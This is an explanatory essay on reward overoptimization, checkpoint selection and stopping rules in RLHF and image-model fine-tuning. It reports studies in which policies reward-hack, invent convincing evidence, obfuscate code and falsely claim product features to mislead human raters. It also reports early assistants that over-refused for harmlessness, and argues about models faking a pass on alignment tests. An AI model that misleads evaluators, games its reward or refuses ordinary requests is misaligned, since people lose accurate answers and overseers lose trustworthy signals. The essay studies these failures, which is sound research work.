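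Later work followed two methods from 2023, DDPO and DRaFT. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action and reinforces the steps that lead to high-scoring images. DRaFT follows the score's gradient back through the steps to find how each parameter should change. Saini and colleagues cite both papers as showing that policies overoptimize a widely used aesthetic predictor. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) note that models tuned with DRaFT sometimes lost diversity and developed visual patterns peculiar to the critic. They also mention a conjecture that methods like DRaFT are especially prone to overoptimization because they use the critic's gradients directly.

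Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open text-to-image model, against several critics and looked at the resulting images. HPS, which scores attractive pictures highly, led to vivid backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colors. Critics that check whether the requested objects are present led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Every critic led to images with broken structure, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

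The critics were poor at detecting these faults. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one that people had marked as flawed. With ties counted as half, the eight existing critics preferred the clean image between 39% and 68% of the time, and HPS did so 53% of the time. An ordinary viewer is a better stopping signal here than a second critic, which is likely to miss the same faults, such as an extra arm.

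### What ended the runs

Published papers often don't make clear how anyone used that advantage. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) tuned Apple's image generator against the HPSv2 reward model and found that the reward model occasionally gave very high scores to poor images. They stopped training early and report fewer structural faults as a result, but they don't say whether they used human judgment or a metric to decide when to stop.

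Chen and colleagues could hardly have used FID to decide when to stop. It rose from 13.0 to 22.5 during ordinary fine-tuning on about a thousand hand-picked images, before HPSv2 came into use, and reached 32.2 by the end. PickScore and the aesthetic score improved at both stages. Chen and colleagues consider FID less reliable after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to move the model away from the distribution of ordinary photographs. But lost variety could also raise FID, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two causes.

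*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares methods after set numbers of training steps. One of its critics scores how well the lettering in an image matches the prompt. Without a KL penalty, that score rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, while the score from HPSv3, a newer preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

Their remedy applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the critic ranks suspiciously high compared with two other models. This kept the lettering score at 0.92 and HPSv3 at 9.75. After 1,400 steps the lettering score had risen to 0.96 and HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51, so the remedy may only postpone the decision about when to stop. He and colleagues also list the two comparison models among their unseen tests, although both had influenced the training. HPSv3 is better evidence because it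 had no influence on the training.

Saini and colleagues provide the clearest record of a run that went too far. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the aesthetic predictor for 200 updates and scored the images with other models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 predict human preference, and CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt:

| Updates | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
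|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.16 | 20.62 | −0.49 | 0.239 | −6.58 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 8.84 | 19.90 | −0.84 | 0.155 | −5.90 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 9.35 | 18.91 | −1.27 | 0.123 | −6.28 | 0.198 |
| 200 | 9.66 | 18.43 | −1.56 | 0.099 | −6.71 | 0.192 |

The HPSv3 score improved at first and ended only slightly below its starting value, so Saini and colleagues overstate the result when they write that every other evaluator collapsed. A team that relied on HPSv3 alone would have seen nothing wrong at update 50. By then, the model had already lost almost all the diversity it was going to lose, so a first check at that point would have come too late.

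This run ended after a fixed number of updates, and no one selected a checkpoint. For some other critics, Saini and colleagues also tried a stopping rule that they had fixed before seeing the numbers. It kept the last checkpoint before any held-out score fell below its earlier best by more than a margin based on statistical uncertainty. The rule preserved 99% of the trained-score gain from the full 100 updates for one critic, 89% for another and 83% for ImageReward. It avoided a decline in the held-out scores while giving up a modest share of the gain, but no human raters checked whether the images at the chosen checkpoints were better.

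Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used a language model to choose which checkpoint to keep. Most of them work at Arena, a company that runs public blind comparisons of AI models, and they trained a reward model on about 5 million of its users' votes. When they tuned the FLUX.2 image generator against this reward model alone, the score kept rising while image quality leveled off and then fell. For each run, they saved five checkpoints, had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare their images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts, and kept the checkpoint that did best.

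With the reward model alone, the best of the five checkpoints won only 50.7% of comparisons, and 41.7% when GPT-5.4 served as a second judge. This supports a criticism in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) that early stopping halts training before the collapse but leaves the causes in place. Stopping can only select the best checkpoint that training against the critic produces. When Ban and colleagues added checks that each image contained what the prompt asked for and, for strict prompts, nothing unwanted, the best checkpoint won 64.2%.

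Human review began after the best checkpoint had been chosen. The team went through 205 of that checkpoint's failures and designed further checks for the two faults that recurred, garbled lettering and a drift towards photographic realism. Arena's users then voted blind on finished models, and the final version of FLUX.2 scored 69 Elo points higher than the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The votes are good evidence that people liked the result, but they came from the same platform as the votes that trained the critic. They are therefore open to Ziegler and colleagues' objection to evaluating a model with the pool of people who trained it.

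### Defects that one image doesn't show

A viewer can see oversaturated colors or a third arm in a single picture. The drift towards realism is harder to notice, because a realistic picture looks fine unless the viewer knows the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. Even then, Ban and colleagues found it hard to judge from one image how much realism was too much, so their automatic check compared each image with the original model's image for the same prompt. A human reviewer could make the same comparison just as easily.

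Lost diversity doesn't show in any single image. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, make it visible by generating several pictures from one prompt, "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant," each from different noise. A model tuned with an existing method varied the scene less than the original did. To measure this, Passaro and colleagues convert each image into a feature vector z of length 1 and calculate

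diversity = 1 − ‖average of z‖²

If all the images are identical, the average also has length 1 and diversity is zero. The more the vectors point in different directions, the shorter their average and the higher the diversity.

Diversity can fall sharply while every image score improves. Saini and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion against PickScore for 200 updates, and all five image scores in the table above ended higher. Diversity, again measured by comparing images for the same prompt, fell from 0.568 to 0.238, mostly in the first 50 updates. Part of this loss may be harmless, since the untuned model made poor pictures at the sampling setting they used. At a setting that suits the model better, a similar run still reduced diversity from 0.325 to 0.144.

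Raters who compare one image from each checkpoint would probably have preferred the later checkpoints throughout. Showing them a large enough sheet of images for each prompt would help. If a model can produce only 50 different pictures for a prompt, all equally likely, a sheet of nine will contain a repeat about 53% of the time.

Copied training images are harder still to detect, because a copy of a real photograph has no visible defect. A generator that only reproduced its training set would do very well on most GAN measures. Evaluators in the HYPE test would be comparing training photographs with each other and could only guess. FID would be close to zero if the real images came from the same set, and the best possible discriminator would give every image a score of 1/2. Zhou and colleagues therefore leave overfitting, along with diversity, outside the scope of their test. A reviewer can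 recognize a copy only by searching the training set for a close match to each output.

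## Choosing among checkpoints by human preference

A team that keeps the checkpoint people rate highest is optimizing a second time, now for human ratings. Optimizing hard enough for a critic's score lowers quality, so optimizing for human ratings could in principle lower it too. The potential harm depends on how strong the selection is.

### How strong the selection is

Suppose a team trains k policies independently by the same procedure and keeps one. Consider any property that a single policy has with probability p, such as a habit of flattering the user. The chosen policy can have the habit only if at least one of the k candidates has it, and the probability of that is at most k·p. However the team chooses, it can't make any property more than k times as likely. It follows that the KL distance between the chosen policy and a randomly drawn candidate is at most log k, or 2.3 nats for ten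 candidates. If the team always keeps the highest-rated one, the best-of-n formula gives

log 10 − 9/10 ≈ 1.4 nats

Training moves a policy much further than choosing among checkpoints does. The final summarizers of Stiennon and colleagues had moved 14 and 18 nats. After a move of 14 nats, a typical summary is about a million times as probable as it was at the start, whereas choosing from ten policies makes nothing more than ten times as probable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports distances typically below 100 nats for a chat assistant trained at Anthropic.

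The difference is larger than this comparison suggests, because the 14 nats apply to each summary and add up to 14,000 over 1,000 posts, while the 1.4 nats are the total for everything the chosen policy will ever write. KL distance is an imperfect way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. But this does not affect the limit of k times the original probability.

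That limit applies only to what the choice adds. If training has already taught nine of ten checkpoints to flatter, and raters like flattery, picking the raters' favorite can hardly make the flattery worse, but it won't remove it either. Neighboring checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so ten of them offer fewer real alternatives than ten separate runs.

### A test kept out of training

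Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether stopping on a second signal is just a gentler way of training on it. Someone who ends a run when both the critic's score and the human rating are high is selecting for some combination of the two, as training on that combination would, but the stopping rule only decides where to end the run. Training on the combination would also change the path of the run, because each step would move the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises it.

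*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose 10% of developers' training ideas produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the developers add the test to the training objective, training will probably make that change, and a model that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

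If they instead save the test for the end, discard every model that fails, and start again with another random idea, Bayes' rule gives

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

About 18% of models pass, so the developers need five or six runs on average. The amount of selection is −log 0.18, or 1.7 nats, regardless of how many runs they need, because they take the first model that passes rather than the best of several.

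MacDermott concedes that real developers don't draw ideas at random, but use earlier test results to decide what to try next. This can overfit the test, though he thinks the problem is much smaller than when they train on it. The benefit also depends on how often ideas work and how much more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

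A reader of his post raised the further difficulty that training ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard, so that no idea works, or easy, so that 20% of ideas do. The average is still 10%. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes will get one even in the hard case, where it is certain to be misaligned. In the easy case it is aligned 69% of the time, so the overall chance of an aligned model drops from 50% to 35%. A long string of failures should lower their confidence further, since failures are more common in the hard case.

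*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, rejects both "never train on the test" and "always train on it." It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on the test usually makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment, but it may also raise the odds that a model is aligned in the first place. In MacDermott's example, keeping the test in reserve gives prior odds of 1/9 times a likelihood ratio of 9, or even odds. If training on the test made the test worthless but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the odds would improve to 3 to 2. The reply recommends using a good test on trial runs to decide which ideas to abandon, and suggests applying the test early, while a model is still too weak to fake a pass.

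The reply also argues that an ordinary training objective may already contain something close to the test. This point matters more for RLHF, because a reward model trained on human choices is such an objective. MacDermott's argument therefore holds only where the critic is wrong and the raters are right. Where both make the same mistake, the policy has in effect been trained on the test.

### One reward model to train, another to stop

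An experiment could measure how much a separate stopping signal helps. Researchers would have a gold model label two separate samples of comparisons and train a reward model on each. They would optimize a policy against one reward model, stop when the other's score peaked, and use the gold model to measure how close the chosen checkpoint came to the best one. They should also try training a single, better reward model on all the comparisons, since a separate stopping model is useful only if it gives better results than that. They could also train the stopping model on unusually hard or deliberately altered examples, so that the two models share fewer errors.

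Bai and colleagues came close to this design. They split their human comparisons in half and trained reward models on each half. They then optimized policies against the models from one half and used the models from the other half only to score the policies. The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Scoring models of all seven sizes evaluated every policy throughout training.

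The two scores agreed closely at first in every run. Later, the held-out models gave lower scores than the model used for training. Lambert reproduces one of these curves, in which the gains stopped carrying over to the held-out model at about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models withstood more optimization. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter model.

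This is good evidence that a held-out reward model can detect some overoptimization, but Bai and colleagues didn't use it to choose checkpoints, and they had no gold model with which to locate the real peak. Ordinary noise in the critic also makes the two scores diverge even while quality is still improving, so a team that stopped when they diverged could stop too soon. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for a different reason, which is that the two sets of reward models may fail in the same places.

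### The winner's curse

Even a perfectly honest human rating misleads when a team reports the highest of several. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and raters judge each in 200 comparisons. The standard error of each reading is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

On average, the highest of ten independent, normally distributed readings lies 1.54 standard errors above their common mean. The best checkpoint will therefore appear to win about 65% of the time, although it is no better than the others. This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of comparisons:

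| Checkpoints, all with a true win rate of 60% | Best reading, 200 comparisons each | Best reading, 1,470 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 62.4% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 62.9% |

Real checkpoints differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let the true win rates of ten checkpoints vary around 60% with a standard deviation of τ, and let s be the standard error of a reading. On average,

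winner's reading = 60 + 1.54 · √(τ² + s²)

winner's true win rate = 60 + 1.54 · τ² / √(τ² + s²)

With τ = 2 points and 200 comparisons each, the winner's measured win rate is about 66.2% and its true win rate is about 61.5%. Only a quarter of the apparent gain is real. This fraction is τ²/(τ² + s²), the same factor that applies to a critic with independent noise. Choosing by measured win rate is still worthwhile, because the winner is 1.5 points better than a random checkpoint, though perfect measurement would have raised that gain to 3.1 points.

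The bias is more harmful when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. If a team requires a measured win rate of at least 65% before release, a single checkpoint with a true win rate of 60% will pass about 9% of the time. With ten such checkpoints, at least one will pass about 59% of the time.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate favors lucky results, so the team should rate the winner again with new comparisons and use only the second result. On average, the second result equals the true win rate because the luck in the first doesn't carry over. With ten checkpoints at 200 comparisons each, this adds 200 comparisons to the original 2,000. The new comparisons should also use new prompts, since the winner may have happened to suit the old ones. If the winner then falls short, the team shouldn't test the runners-up in turn until one passes, because that would again favor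 lucky results.

The winner's curse is small when there are enough votes and the candidates differ enough. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on the choices of a different reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, then voted on the results. The test also included three unmodified models for comparison. It collected 12,190 votes, and each model appeared in about 2,000 of them.

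The best version scored 1216 on the site's Elo-like scale. The original model scored 1178, and four of the nine versions scored slightly below it. The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and their margins of error imply a standard error of about 5. By the reasoning above, more than 90% of the winner's lead over the average was real, and a new round of voting should lower its score by only about 2 points.

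But the votes measured preference, and Frick and colleagues point out that preference doesn't always coincide with correctness. They found that a reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices was a better guide to these scores than its accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A team that chose its reward model by such a vote would therefore favor the one that best predicts human choices.

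### Using the same raters again and again

Choosing one of ten checkpoints is a weak filter because it can make a property at most ten times as likely, but teams make many such choices. If each round starts from the previous winner, these limits multiply, so six rounds can make a property up to a million times as likely. Over years of runs, recipes and releases, the human rating can become a training target for the organization, even though no gradient passes through it.

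Machine learning has the same difficulty with a holdout set, the data that researchers keep out of training to test the result. Suppose a team fixes m candidates before looking at any results and tests each on the same n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured win rate lies within

√( log(2m/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one. For n = 1,470 and δ = 5%, this is 4.5 points for ten candidates and 6.0 points for a thousand. A holdout set can thus serve for a great many tests, so long as the results of earlier tests have no influence on later candidates.

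Suppose a team tries 20 small changes to its training recipe, none of which has any real effect. On a fixed set of prompts, each change shifts the measured win rate by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the team tests all 20 separately and adopts the best, it will see a false gain of about 0.9 points. If it instead tries them one after another and keeps every change that seems to help, each trial adds 0.2 points on average. Assuming the effects add up, the false gain would reach 4 points after 20 changes and 20 points after 100.

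One defense is to tell the developers only whether each candidate passed. Twenty such answers could lead them to at most about a million different candidates, and with a million in place of m, the formula still guarantees an error of at most about 7.7 points. Exact scores allow far more possible sequences of answers, so the guarantee is much weaker.

Unlike a fixed holdout set, human raters don't give exactly the same answers each time, so some of the random error in their votes is new in every round. Their habits persist, though, and so do the quirks of any prompts the team reuses. Fresh votes from the same people therefore help correct for random error, but not for gradual adaptation to what those people like.

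When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first reviewed their crowdworkers on one platform, they found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The team chose which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote. For about five weeks, it deployed new policies roughly every week, often several at once, and used the workers' choices to see which was ahead. It also added those choices to the training data for later reward models, which made the choices much less useful as an independent check on progress.

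Bai and colleagues thought that studying overoptimization rigorously required a stricter comparison. Crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in a run, and researchers compare the resulting Elo scores with the reward model's predictions. A gain of 1 in the reward model's score should correspond to a gain of about 174 Elo points. If the snapshots gain less than that, the reward model has become overconfident.

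A single overall rating can also hide that a policy has passed its peak on one quality but not on another. Many of Bai and colleagues' earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, whereas being helpful takes more skill. In one run, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside that range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too far for harmlessness and probably not far enough for helpfulness. Choosing a different checkpoint could not fix that run, but raters can at least reveal such an imbalance if the team reports their judgments separately for each kind of prompt.

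### Testing private variants by public vote

Chatbot Arena let companies make this kind of selection using public votes. They could enter unreleased models under false names, collect votes on them, and then decide which one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million votes covering 243 models. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

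The companies didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped, so a public score could be the highest of many, which is the winner's curse on a larger scale. The version on the leaderboard also wasn't necessarily the one customers could use.

Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage with a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In a test on the site itself, they submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

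Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena, which runs the site and had its own reputation to defend, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain came from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. An 11-point advantage means winning 51.6% of comparisons against an otherwise equal opponent.

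LMArena's estimate is believable as a measure of luck alone. A simple calculation for 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each puts the best score about 14 points too high. LMArena also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. The margins were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. But even a difference due to chance can move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is harder to explain by chance, though Singh and colleagues present it as the gap between the highest and lowest scores they obtained.

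Singh and colleagues wanted a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time from each company. They also wanted every score published permanently, so that anyone could see how many attempts preceded a good result. LMArena instead said it would state explicitly that every company may test several variants. If a company had tested more than 10 in parallel, LMArena would treat the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

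Collecting fresh votes corrects for lucky scores, but those votes come from the same public. If a company picks the variant that best suits Arena's voters, that variant will score well again. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and holds that any sizable gain must come from a real improvement. Singh and colleagues argue that companies are adapting to the Arena instead of improving their models in general. Testing private variants also gives companies more data to adapt with. Running three variants instead of one raised the share of the site's prompts that Singh's team collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

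To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising its share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed examples and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how many human votes the extra training would win.

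## What happens when raters share the critic's errors

In RLHF, a mistake that raters make consistently can distort both the training and the decision about when to stop it. Suppose raters tend to believe answers that quote statistics. The reward model learns from their choices to score such answers higher, and training then teaches the policy to quote statistics, whether real or invented. When similar raters later compare checkpoints, they prefer the later ones because those quote more statistics. Human ratings can then keep rising after the answers have started to become less accurate, in which case a team that waits for ratings to peak will stop training too late.

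Errors that only the critic makes are less dangerous because people can see them, as they did with the garbled Reddit summaries. Gao and colleagues fitted laws of overoptimization, but their experiments can't show what happens when raters share the critic's errors. They acknowledge that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between people's labels and what people actually want.

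### A model of the shared error

A small model shows how much a shared error can cost. Suppose the truth follows the best-of-n curve from the earlier example, with d again the square root of the KL distance:

T = d(1 − 0.25d)

Suppose also that the human rating is the truth plus an error that grows with optimization:

H = T + sd

Here s is the rate at which optimization makes outputs more convincing without making them better. The rating peaks where its slope is zero:

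1 + s − 0.5d = 0, so d = 2(1 + s)

Substituting this into the first formula gives T = 1 − s² at the point where raters stop.

| s | Raters stop at d | KL distance (nats) | Human rating there | Truth there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 25 | 6.25 | −1.25 |

Without a shared error, both curves peak at d = 2. With s = 0.1, raters lose only 1% of the possible gain. With s = 0.5, they stop at d = 3 and lose a quarter of it. With s = 1, they stop at d = 4, where the rating is highest but the outputs are no better than before training.

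The model assumes that the raters' error grows in proportion to d and never levels off. Real raters may tire of a trick after seeing it often, which would make the rating turn down sooner. A constant error would do no harm, since raters who overrate every checkpoint equally still find the right peak. The model also treats truth as a single number, assumes people measure H without noise, takes its curve for T from experiments that used a gold model in place of people, and uses arbitrary values of s.

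In practice, s would depend on the critic as well as the raters. If raters have a weakness that the critic didn't learn, training doesn't specifically push the model to exploit it. Hiring more raters doesn't reduce s if they all share the same bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets systematically favored one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

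### Two early cases

Christiano and colleagues encountered a shared error in 2017, when they used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball. Raters who saw the clips mistook this for a grasp, and the critic learned to reward it. Watching the clips longer would have helped little, because they contained too few clues to depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge distances.

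Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer is another case. It learned to copy sentences because its labelers liked copied sentences. The team later described the results as good according to the labelers but fairly poor according to the researchers. The researchers had decided what the summaries were for, and the labelers' ratings had stopped measuring how well the summaries served that purpose. The summarizer's high win rate did not reveal this. The researchers' opinion isn't the truth either, and a copied sentence is at least unlikely to misstate its source.

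### An experiment with human evaluators

Neither case shows how often people accept wrong outputs, or whether training makes them do so more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish the reward used in training (C), the verdict of a person with limited time (H), and actual correctness (T). They hypothesized that raising C would also raise H without changing T much, because the critic inherits people's weaknesses.

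The first task was to answer questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a task-specific reward model, trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and another against a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

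The second task was to write Python programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. People's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness, so training rewarded something closer to human opinion than to correctness.

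For the passages, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run tests. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether they came from the policy before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Confidence above 50% in an output counted as approval.

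| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

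Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model, 23.5 points with the general one and 18.3 points for the programs. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Their sampling plan implies about 100 such questions per comparison, which gives each rise a standard error of about 7 points. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing.

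The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the policy was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply careless with the later outputs. On the passages, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. On the programs, they rose for 90%, but that result comes from only ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

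The evaluators' comments help explain their mistakes. The policy invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and after training its inventions were more convincing. In an argument about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of dollar figures, and the evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained policy also argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier version had sometimes switched answers partway through.

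The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. For one problem, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program was closer to correct, passing 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find because it failed the evaluator's first test.

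A team that chose between the two versions by human approval would have kept the trained policy in all three cases and gained almost nothing in correctness. Wen and colleagues note that developers who check a few outputs themselves can be misled in the same way. A classifier that reads a model's internal activations did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment, although a similar classifier had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

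Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. But approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because this training didn't reward good explanations and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. A team that used approval to choose between the two kinds of training could have rejected the more accurate policy.

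### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had meant to build on Wen and colleagues' experiment when they examined its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports what they found, which weakened the experiment's strong case for the shared-error argument. When they reran the training on passages with the general reward model, the critic's score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But the trained policies each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

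The cause seemed to be missing text. The code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage, only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. Since the policy usually couldn't determine the right answer and the critic couldn't identify it, training could improve almost nothing except how convincing the arguments sounded.

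The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged the policy to write dense programs, which would explain some of the loss of readability without any pressure to mislead.

They then repaired the one setup they had rerun. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. The critic's score and accuracy now both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

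In another run, they kept the new model and the reasoning but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the critic's score rose. This counts against their claim that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking. The change of model or the added reasoning must have contributed too, but they lacked the computing budget to test each separately.

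Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design. They argued that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long passage, and that common training software also cuts long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither restriction. The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, because the human evaluators had the passage and could look up a suspicious quotation. The reward models couldn't, so they were much easier to fool than the people they were supposed to imitate.

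The critique does not change the finding that people accepted more of the wrong outputs after training. It does weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF produces a policy with this effect, since a competent developer would normally give the critic the text under discussion. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

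They also did not measure whether the remaining wrong answers of their repaired policy had become more convincing. Accuracy can rise at the same time as the false positive rate, and the harm depends on both:

share of outputs that are wrong but accepted = share that are wrong × false positive rate

Suppose the repaired policy had made wrong answers as convincing as the original one did, raising the false positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of outputs that are wrong but accepted would still have fallen, from 0.51 × 0.467 = 24% to 0.28 × 0.702 = 20%, so training would have been worthwhile despite making people worse judges. The danger for a stopping rule comes later in a run, when accuracy has leveled off and the policy can still become more persuasive.

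### Satisfied customers and bad purchases

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracked satisfaction and truth throughout training. The policy being trained was an assistant that advised customers of an online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose from three products or buy nothing. The assistant had a list of the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. After deciding, the customer rated the service. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and supplied the ratings for training.

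This experiment used the value of the customer's decision as the ground truth. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

When Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model learned from these ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the value of the decisions fell below zero. The policy learned to claim that products had features they lacked. This result is close to the model's behavior when s is large. A rule that waited for satisfaction to decline would never have ended the run, even though the best checkpoint for the customer was near the beginning.

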